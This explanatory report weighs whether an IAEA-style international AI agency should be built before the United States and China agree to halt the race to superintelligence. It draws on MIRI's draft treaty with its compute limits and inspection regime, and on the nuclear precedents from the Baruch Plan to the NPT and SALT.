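# Whether to build international AI institutions before great powers agree to halt the race to superintelligence

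## What is the dispute, and who takes which side?

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying, and many researchers and some of the companies' leaders think the attempt could end in catastrophe. One much-discussed proposal is an international agency that would inspect AI facilities roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear ones.

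The dispute is about when to build international AI institutions. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers work, have not agreed to stop racing toward superintelligence. Some people think an inspectorate is pointless until they agree, because inspectors need a rule to check compliance with. Others reply that the two governments will never accept a rule until somebody has built a way to verify compliance. A third group expects regulation to come mostly from national laws, with other countries brought in later and no prior treaty.

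The word "superintelligence" no longer has a single meaning. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three leaders of the company behind ChatGPT, used it for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly any mental task a person can. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its preferred name for AI in general, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So when American officials speak of a "superintelligence dialogue" with Beijing, they mean a dialogue about AI, and the name alone doesn't show that either government has taken up the question of machines beyond human control.

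### The race, and what it would take to end it

A race, in the sense that matters here, is a competition in which each company or state speeds up, or takes more risk, for fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. A laboratory that spends three extra months testing a model gives its competitors three months, and it has no assurance that they will spend the time the same way. MIRI's *Summary* of a treaty that it has drafted describes this as a coordination problem: it is in nobody's interest to build superhuman machines that go rogue, but more capable AI also brings real benefits, and those are what keep everyone moving. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants the development of superintelligence stopped.)

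American AI companies are competing with one another, and the United States is competing with China. Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, distinguished these two contests in a late 2024 interview with Davies, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The gap may be wider in compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the calculations done on them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, guessed in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. The US government intends to keep its lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and in the same week, AsiaOne reports, the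 Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Proposals differ in how much they would restrict AI development. A halt is a binding commitment not to develop AI beyond a stated limit until agreed conditions are met. MIRI's governance team published a model of one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would forestall superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The team concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. A slowdown, or "pacing", reduces the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping them. OpenAI's 2023 text contained an early version, a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month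 pause on frontier models, signed by Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among others, falls somewhere between a halt and a slowdown, because the pause was temporary and developers did not have to meet any condition before resuming.

The two governments have got no further than dialogue, which demands less than any of these. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement contains no commitment to slow development. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had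 not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. As of early December, neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

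An inspector would have work to do under a halt or a slowdown, but not under a dialogue. A halt sets a limit, and the inspector checks whether anyone has crossed it. A slowdown is harder to verify because someone must measure how capable a model is and then how fast that capability is rising.

### From the atomic agency to an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA is an intergovernmental agency in Vienna, founded in 1957. It now carries out the main checks under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came more than a decade later and under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The agency also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, sets safety standards, and runs a centre that spreads information quickly in a nuclear emergency. It is best known for its safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to detect whether a state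 has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It has no power to punish. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, explains that the agency inspects, weighs the evidence and can refer a case to the UN Security Council, after which the outcome depends on what governments choose to do.

People who want an AI counterpart to the IAEA differ on what it should do. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage describes access as a central ingredient. The agency would see into at least part of the world's compute supply chains, so it would know where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium, and could inspect them. Other versions add safety standards for AI developers, or a duty to spread the benefits of AI around the world.

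The idea of an international AI authority reached a wide public on 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed a model, and set security requirements for it. Tracking compute and energy use would make the scheme practicable. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. OpenAI proposed that companies first do voluntarily what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put the same measures into force.

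This text, the first proposal for an "IAEA for AI", called for supervising superintelligence, with an annual limit on the pace of development as one option, though people often cite it as a call to stop. Its writers assumed superintelligence would arrive. They thought preventing its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders grows. Prevention, they said, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

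António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within three weeks. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reported that he told journalists on 12 June he would favour an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today". He had no power to create one, and PassBlue's *Trending UN News Week Ending June 16* (2023) noted that he left the decision to member states and did not explain who would pay.

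Afina and Lewis (2023) objected at once in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, arguing that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to hold. By the following March, Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded. Carnegie argued that AI raised too many kinds of problems, involved too many kinds of actors, and had arrived when geopolitical conditions were too poor for one body to handle it. It expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead, and noted that the advisory board Guterres had convened also assumed in its interim report that there would be several.

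AI companies revived the proposal for a single agency in June 2026. At the start of the month, Anthropic wrote that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. It cited internal evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models train their own more capable successors, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published a statement of the company's plans, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which said there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They said one of its goals should be to "make it possible for the world to take coordinated action", and gave slowing frontier development, when needed, as an example. Company leaders called for a slowdown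 again in September.

The June 2026 call is bolder than the 2023 text about the organisation's purpose and vaguer about how it would work. Slowing down, one option among several in 2023, is now a stated reason for having the organisation. The call omits the earlier inspections, audits and thresholds, and it gives no date, list of members or first step. The same document puts an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's current goals and says the company expects AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Gizmodo adds that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A cynic will conclude that OpenAI gives up nothing by making the call. But the call is also what one would expect from a company in a race as defined above. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape", and a firm that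 believes this has reason to ask for a slowdown that binds everyone while it keeps racing.

### The three views

The agreement-first view is that an IAEA-style body becomes useful only once the great powers have agreed to stop racing. Until then, its inspectors have no limit to check, and designing it takes diplomats' time away from the agreement. Treaty campaigners are the closest to this view. Andrea Miotti, who runs the advocacy group ControlAI, calls for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), starting from the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That falls short of the full agreement-first view, because someone can want a treaty without thinking an earlier agency would be useless. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), from the companion website to a book by two MIRI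 researchers, comes closer. It considers whether states might prefer smaller steps that let AI research continue and only keep a later shutdown possible, and advises against them.

On the domestic-first view, the leading states can curb the race without a prior treaty by passing national laws and then jointly pressuring everyone else. Tegmark is its clearest named proponent. In the interview with Davies, he pictured China imposing safety standards on Chinese companies to keep them from causing harm, and the United States doing the same "not to appease China" but for its own purposes. Once both countries have rules at home, each has a motive to press its allies to adopt them. The argument rests on his claim that the contest is a "suicide race", in which whoever builds an uncontrollable machine loses along with everybody else. If he is right, a government gives up nothing worth having when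 it restrains its own companies, so it can act without a promise from its rival.

Supporters of the institution-first view want to build the body, or at least its technical core, now, so that an agreement becomes possible. Altman and Pachocki take a similar position when they describe an organisation that would make coordinated slowing possible, although they write "ultimately" rather than "now". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the reasoning in *Import AI 468* (2026). He compares AI development to a car with an accelerator, no brake pedal and hardly any instruments, and welcomes proposals to add the missing parts before an emergency. He was discussing advice to the US government from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which recommended creating "option value" for international cooperation on the automation of AI research. The institute also recommended, in the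 same list, extending the American lead. One programme can evidently include preparing both to cooperate and to win, which is partly why treaty advocates are uneasy about preparation.

### What divides them

Much of the dispute is about what an agency can do without a rule to enforce. An IAEA inspector compares what a state has declared with what is in the building, and the comparison has consequences because the state has made a commitment. If the same inspector visited an AI data centre in 2026, she could count the chips and perhaps learn what they were computing, but nothing she found would be a violation. This is the strongest point for those who want an agreement first. But the powers that OpenAI listed in 2023 do not all depend on a limit in the same way. Testing for compliance requires a standard, but an agency could track compute and energy without one, and could also work out how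 to inspect a data centre without exposing its owner's secrets. Those who would build institutions first mostly have tasks like these in mind.

The two sides also disagree about what makes powerful states accept a rule. Treaty campaigners tend to think states will accept one if they are convinced of the danger. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* imagines that the leaders of six major powers, including the United States and China, sincerely believe their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence, and argues that even a head of state who disagreed would hardly dare to defy them. Tegmark thinks a state's interest in not being harmed by its own companies is enough. Those who want to build institutions first think states need confidence that the other side cannot cheat. Wasil gives the standard version of this argument, that states can make agreements about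 advanced AI if they have reason to think they would detect a breach. He also gives the standard cautionary example, the nuclear deal with Iran. IAEA inspections were in place, but they did not keep the United States in the deal once its government no longer wanted it, and it left in 2018, two years after the deal took effect.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Someone could think an agency would have almost nothing to do without a rule and still want it built, because they believe no rule will come otherwise. Someone else could think an early agency would do useful work but doubt that the work would change Washington's or Beijing's position.

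The two governments' public statements are weak evidence on the second question. Trump's stated reason in September for being reluctant to add guardrails was that he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say that China's compliance would be impossible to check. Taken at face value, that supports the treaty campaigners' diagnosis that the obstacle is a government that wants to win, and that better inspection techniques would not change its mind. But a state may want the lead because it assumes that its rival would not stop, or would only pretend to, in which case the wish to win is partly a verification problem. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according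 to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nobody has yet offered either leader a limit that he could check, so it is hard to know whether he would refuse one.

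## Which tasks of an IAEA-style body depend on a prior agreement?

An IAEA-style body could usefully assess the science, help write standards, collect incident reports and count chips while the United States and China are still racing to superintelligence. Inspecting data centres and referring violations are harder to justify at that stage because both require an agreed rule, though that rule can be far milder than a halt.

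*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, and that several writers would combine parts of the IAEA with parts of other bodies. One such body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. The tasks of an IAEA-style body need different kinds of consent and access, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

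| Task | Whose consent it needs | What access it needs | Value while no limit on AI is in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | Nobody's for public sources; developers' for the rest | Publications, company announcements, trade data | High |
| Technical standards | The states or companies that adopt them | Expertise, most of it inside AI companies | Real, if large markets require compliance |
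| Incident reporting | Whoever had the incident | Reports, and a contact on each side | Real, within what people choose to report |
| Evaluation of models | The developer's, and in practice its government's | Anything from ordinary use of a model to its internal workings | Some; a bad result obliges nobody to act |
| Accounting for chips | Nobody's for the largest sites; governments' for a full register | Satellite images and sales records, then site lists and serial numbers | Real, as a baseline for a later limit |
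| Inspection of data centres | The host state's and the operator's | Entry to the building, operating records | Little beyond practice, unless states at least have a duty to report |
| Referral of violations | That of the powers that would have to enforce the rule | Evidence of a breach | None |

### What each task needs

Scientific assessment depends least on a prior agreement. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. One of the strongest candidates was the Open Source Information System, a database that gathers news reports, journal articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Independent researchers could build an AI version without asking any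 state or company, but it would miss whatever developers keep secret.

Assessment may even be worth more before a limit than after one. Wasil notes that states needed a shared view of the danger before they could form the IAEA, and that the use of atomic weapons in the Second World War had given them one. Experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. A body that narrowed this disagreement would help meet one of the conditions for a limit.

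Incident reporting doesn't depend on a limit, since the US and China have agreed to open a channel for it without agreeing to a limit. Wasil suggests that an AI counterpart to the IAEA's emergency centre could make sure that such channels work and that developers have emergency plans. For more routine information, Krawec points to the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, under which states report more to the agency than they have to, and more often. AI companies could likewise report known cases of misuse or the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), though they would choose what to leave out. Krawec thinks governments could get companies to disclose more by warning that they will legislate otherwise.

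A technical standard has force when somebody who controls access to a market requires it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an institution based on this principle in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries after checking that their national regulators enforce those standards on companies. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

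The main precedent is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results. If the US regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO minimums. So two rivals already enforce the same international standards through their own laws. A treaty may not even be necessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a proposal to coordinate oversight of compute along the lines of the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance.

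The certification scheme does need an agreement, but only on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues make it conditional on "sufficient international consensus", and suggest that a small group of states might start without the others. They concede that the leading AI states have less in common than the established nuclear powers, which shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. A certificate would show only that a country regulates its AI companies to the agreed standard, so a well-regulated company could still build superintelligence unless the standard forbade it.

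Evaluating models can expose developers' secrets. Some tests need only ordinary use of a model, but others need its internal parameters and details of how the developer trained it. Trager and colleagues think technical secrets would probably leak through an international body that examined the most advanced companies, so they leave that work to each company's home regulator. Developers sometimes accept outside tests that no law requires. By 2023 the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, had tested systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. The results of such tests are informative, but a developer may carry on despite a bad one. Testers may also fail to draw out a dangerous ability, so a good result doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

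Whether an agency needs a prior agreement to find AI chips depends largely on how small a cluster it has to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that need little or no access from the suspected state, such as satellite images and intelligence, from those that need its approval and those that need rules about hardware. MIRI's team thinks intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 advanced chips, is unsure about 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. A complete register therefore needs governments to compel disclosure. Each government could do that at home by ordinary legislation, but Krawec considers an international hardware inventory a distant prospect because a central body would first need the power to demand one.

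Even a partial count of chips is useful before states agree on a limit, because untracked chips will be harder to find later. But a rival could use a list of a state's data centres to choose targets, so a government that expects the race to continue has reason to withhold it.

Inspection requires a state's consent, and states sometimes have their own reasons to give it. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, which carry more weight than a notice saying that the owner of the house has checked the lift. Trager and colleagues propose something similar for smaller countries, with the international body monitoring companies at the government's request. Such inspections serve states that want to prove they meet a standard, but the leading AI powers have not yet agreed on one.

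Referring violators to the UN Security Council is the task that depends most on a prior rule, but a rule isn't enough. Wasil gives two examples from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the chemical weapons ban. In 2021 it found Syria in violation and suspended some of its privileges, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but there was no official OPCW investigation. If an AI agency referred the United States or China to the Security Council, that state could veto measures against itself. Wasil still thinks inspectors are worth having because a trusted body can establish facts that governments then use in their arguments. But in the arrangement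 he discusses, the inspectors have a prohibition to check, because only a joint international laboratory may do the most advanced research.

### The body in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI's team, combines the halt and the agency in one text. It would ban large training runs and create an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body to police the ban.

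The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts a budget that its members pay for, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Technical Body's Director-General. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Technical Body has divisions for chip tracking and manufacturing, chip-use verification, research controls, information, technical reviews, finance and legal compliance. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the technical limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

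Other countries may join and recommend amendments, but they get no vote unless they gain a seat on the Council. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay based on 128 historical arms-control agreements, argues that this pattern is common, with monitoring powers and compliance burdens growing together while the power to contest a finding grows more slowly. *Article III* of a related draft on the If Anyone Builds It website spreads authority more widely by creating a council of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members, which can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. Smaller states would gain a say, but the United States and China would each lose the power to stop inspectors at the border and might refuse to sign for that reason.

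The draft limits training by the amount of computation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetical steps that chips perform. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling the Technical Body. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer's government must report the run beforehand, with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, apart from exceptions that the Technical Body may grant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10²³. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the 10²⁴ limit for new models.

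MIRI's team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute as a fallback for a similar reason. Ideally, an international body might approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, but the science is too undeveloped for that.

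The rule for chips follows from the rule for training. A "covered chip cluster" is any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to gather all such clusters into declared facilities, would update a register of them every 90 days, and would need the Technical Body's approval to move any AI chips. The threshold of 16 is based on how long training would take. On assumptions that MIRI's team calls realistic but optimistic, one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, an owner of sixteen undeclared chips could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would find it impractical to reach the ban at 10²⁴, which would take two years.

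Without a cap on training, there would be little reason to set the threshold at 16 chips. Trager and colleagues, who wanted licensing rather than a halt, suggested covering data centres with more than 1,000 high-end chips. They also gave 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a threshold above which a developer would need a licence. An agency that learned to measure computing power could therefore use the same skill to support a ban or a much milder rule.

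Challenge inspections are for suspected undeclared sites. If a state presents evidence and the Council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most twenty such inspections a year, by inspectors whom both sides had approved. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. If either is the suspect, the draft agreement therefore relies on the other for enforcement, though the agency can supply evidence. Each government runs its own verification effort with its own intelligence services, and the Technical Body must give both of them everything it learns. A state with credible evidence of a violation may also take "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military force as a last resort, and the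 Council reviews them.

If the two governments set up this body without the halt, the research-controls division would have no forbidden research to look for, and the inspectors at training sites would have nothing to approve or refuse. The chip-use division would have no prohibited computing to distinguish from permitted computing. Few owners or governments would agree to move chips into monitored buildings, where a foreign power could more easily disable them, if no one else accepted restraints in return. Chip tracking would remain, as would the part of the information division that receives declarations. Technical reviewers could still test models, though the draft gives them that job mainly so that they can judge whether the limits need changing.

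MIRI's team draws a similar line in its appendices. It thinks governments could begin some measures today, including tracking chips, sharing the locations of large data centres, opening hotlines, and testing verification methods with satellite data. The team doesn't expect states to go straight to the full agreement, and it sketches a hypothetical path there. The two powers first track hardware and start research on verification, then notify each other of major training runs, then negotiate limits while testing inspection methods. The formal institution and the limits both come in the fourth stage. MIRI, one of the strongest advocates of a halt, would therefore start several of the agency's tasks before the halt but wait until then to create the agency itself.

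### One data centre under three sets of rules

An inspector from an international agency might arrive at a data centre where 10,000 H100s have been training a model for ten full days. At the speed MIRI's team assumes, the chips together perform 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run would have used about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If there is no rule, an inspector can visit only with the operator's permission. She can count the chips, read the power meters and, if the operator shows her the logs, estimate the size of the training run. She might report that a company is training a model with 10,000 chips and has used 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP so far. Other governments would learn something about the scale of the work, and her agency would gain practice in measuring training runs. That practice could matter later if, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues, whether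 an agreement is politically feasible can depend on verification. But her report obliges nobody to do anything, and the operator can refuse further visits.

Now suppose that states have accepted only a duty to report any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, including the number of chips and the expected total. The government under inspection has declared a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector's estimate is well above that, so she can report a discrepancy. The government must then correct its declaration or explain why she is wrong, but the run continues. This is close to ordinary IAEA accounting. Had the government declared 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have reported that everything was in order, however dangerous the resulting model might be. Her visit gives other states evidence about whether this government tells the truth, which they would want before accepting anything stricter.

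Under MIRI's cap, the run became illegal after about 28 hours, when it passed 10²⁴ FLOP. It should never have started, because American and Chinese inspectors would have had to approve it at the site. Under the draft, the parties must assume that any unauthorised development that breaks the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and the inspector doesn't have to prove that aim or show that the model is dangerous. The government must stop the run, and the Technical Body must pass her findings to Washington and Beijing. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the government give up hardware or call for sanctions. If the data centre is in the United States or China, that government can veto all of these measures, and the effect of the inspector's report depends on how the other government responds.

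Her report also has to arrive in time. Brundage warns that the decisive step in a dash for dangerous AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he says it might also take months. A host has 24 hours to open a suspected site. By the draft's own numbers, 10,000 chips could do 86 per cent of the computing that the cap allows for a single run in that time, and 100,000 chips could pass the cap in under three hours. Occasional visits would miss most runs that short, so the draft requires continuous monitoring at every declared site.

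## In nuclear arms control, which came first, the agency or the agreement?

The agency came first. The IAEA opened in 1957, almost thirteen years before the NPT came into force in 1970. But the agency had hardly anything to inspect until the United States and the Soviet Union decided, during the 1960s, that neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Even then, it had no authority over those two countries' weapons. So people who want an AI agreement first and people who want an AI institution first can both cite the IAEA.

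### The Baruch Plan

In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly about a covenant to control the bomb. Stimson warned that the Soviets would not take seriously an approach from "any international group of nations", according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for more than two decades. Truman took the matter to the United Nations instead, and in January 1946 the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission.

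American officials under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drafted a plan for international control of atomic energy. They thought inspection would fail if governments stayed free to run their own nuclear industries, so they proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity. It would also do research because, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a new threat. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added automatic punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working.

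Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. They would discuss how to check compliance only after that.

Each government had picked the order that suited it. Baruch's plan would have left the United States with a nuclear monopoly while the authority was being set up, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. A different order would probably not have saved the talks, because Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build his own bomb. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its policies without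 outside control. The aide concluded that even an American halt in bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspectors. The Americans never considered changing the main parts of their plan.

The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946. In June 1947 it proposed a system of reports and inspections that Fischer compares to the one in the NPT, except that it would also have covered the two superpowers. The United States and its allies found the controls inadequate. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, and the commission gave up at the end of that year after 200 sessions. The episode is poor evidence on whether the agency or the agreement should come first, because neither government wanted the deal the talks were meant to produce.

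### An agency with nothing to inspect

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed something smaller, an agency that the nuclear powers could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection. They would contribute fissile material (the uranium or plutonium used in bombs) to an international bank, which would lend it for peaceful uses. As the bank grew, military stocks would shrink until neither side had enough for a decisive attack.

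Moscow replied that a ban on nuclear weapons should come first. On 1 May 1954 Washington told the Soviets that it would create the agency with or without them, and seven friendly governments joined it in drafting a statute. The Soviet Union entered the talks in July 1955. Twelve countries finished most of the text by April 1956, 81 countries approved it that October, and the statute came into force in July 1957. So the agency did rest on an agreement between the superpowers, though a modest one. Fischer considers that agreement, together with progress in other talks, the first major thaw in their relations since the war.

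The statute imposed few obligations. Members had to pay their share of the budget, and a country had to admit inspectors only if it took the agency's help or invited them. But the drafters deliberately left room for more. In an early text, they foresaw that the agency could take on universal safeguards "if and when the Great Powers agree". At the Soviet Union's suggestion, the agency would report matters of international security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

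Eisenhower's bank came to nothing. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Fischer calls the scheme a "technical fix" and thinks no such scheme could have shrunk the arsenals until the two governments had decided to shrink them. Inspection fared little better at first. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that when the agency opened it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The United States preferred to supply its partners directly and check on them itself. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, said after a visit that the Cold War raged more fiercely in the agency's boardroom than at the UN. The governors spent week-long meetings on such questions as who should represent China. The staff worked instead on technical assistance and the medical and agricultural uses of radiation. They carried out their first safeguards inspection in 1962,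 at a research reactor in Norway.

### A rule for everyone else

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into looking for common ground. In 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It has no inspectorate. Each side could detect such tests with its own instruments from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and the nuclear powers used them to go on developing new weapons, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recalls. (IPPNW is a federation of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons.)

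In the same year, American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China would follow in 1964, and Moscow particularly feared a West German one. Although the superpowers could not agree to disarm, they could agree that no more countries should get nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they put forward identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. The article on inspection was blank because they had not yet settled whether the IAEA would inspect Western Europe, where the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) already had its own inspectors. They completed the article in January 1968. The treaty opened for signature that July and came into force in March 1970.

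The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up the bomb and accept IAEA safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The agency's governors approved the model for these "comprehensive" safeguards in 1971. A state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect in good time whether enough material for one bomb, or about eight kilograms in the case of plutonium, has gone missing.

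None of this applied to the superpowers' weapons. Their first limits on those came in May 1972, with the two SALT I agreements. One restricted missile defences to two sites on each side, and the other capped launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Neither involved the IAEA or any other international agency. Each government monitored the other by satellite, promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and took complaints to a joint commission. SALT I is the closest parallel to a US-Chinese limit on AI, because the two countries in the race were restraining themselves. But they limited only what their satellites could count. Satellites could detect a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile carried, and both sides went on to fit missiles with several warheads.

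### The warhead count

The figures below come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, except those for 1960, which come from Fischer. From 1965 on, the American figures match the official ones in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia | Both | Agency and agreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
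| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 2,622 | Talks on the IAEA's statute |
| 1960 | 18,700 | 1,700 | 20,400 | IAEA open, but no inspections yet |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 37,283 | Partial Test Ban in force |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 46,754 | NPT and SALT I in force |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 61,950 | NPT in force, SALT I launcher cap expired |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 29,083 | Cold War over, START I in force |
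| 2020 | 3,750 | 4,310 | 8,060 | New START in force |

The combined US and Soviet arsenal was more than twenty times larger in 1985 than in 1955. The agency did not slow the superpowers, and Fischer writes that for nearly forty years it was "essentially irrelevant" to the arms race.

But the same numbers also cast doubt on the power of agreements to limit stockpiles. The Soviet stockpile doubled in the decade after 1975, with the NPT in force and SALT I recently signed. The American one had peaked in 1967, before either treaty existed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, put the world's peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. They note that most of the reduction since then happened in the 1990s, although officials like to credit more recent treaties. START I did cap each side at 6,000 deployed warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and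 Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Total Inventory* (2017). But Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, explain that the agreements have traditionally ignored warheads in storage and have not required anyone to destroy a warhead. The end of the Cold War seems to have mattered more than any agreement. New START, the last of the series, has now expired, and Kristensen and colleagues find that the world's usable stockpiles are growing again.

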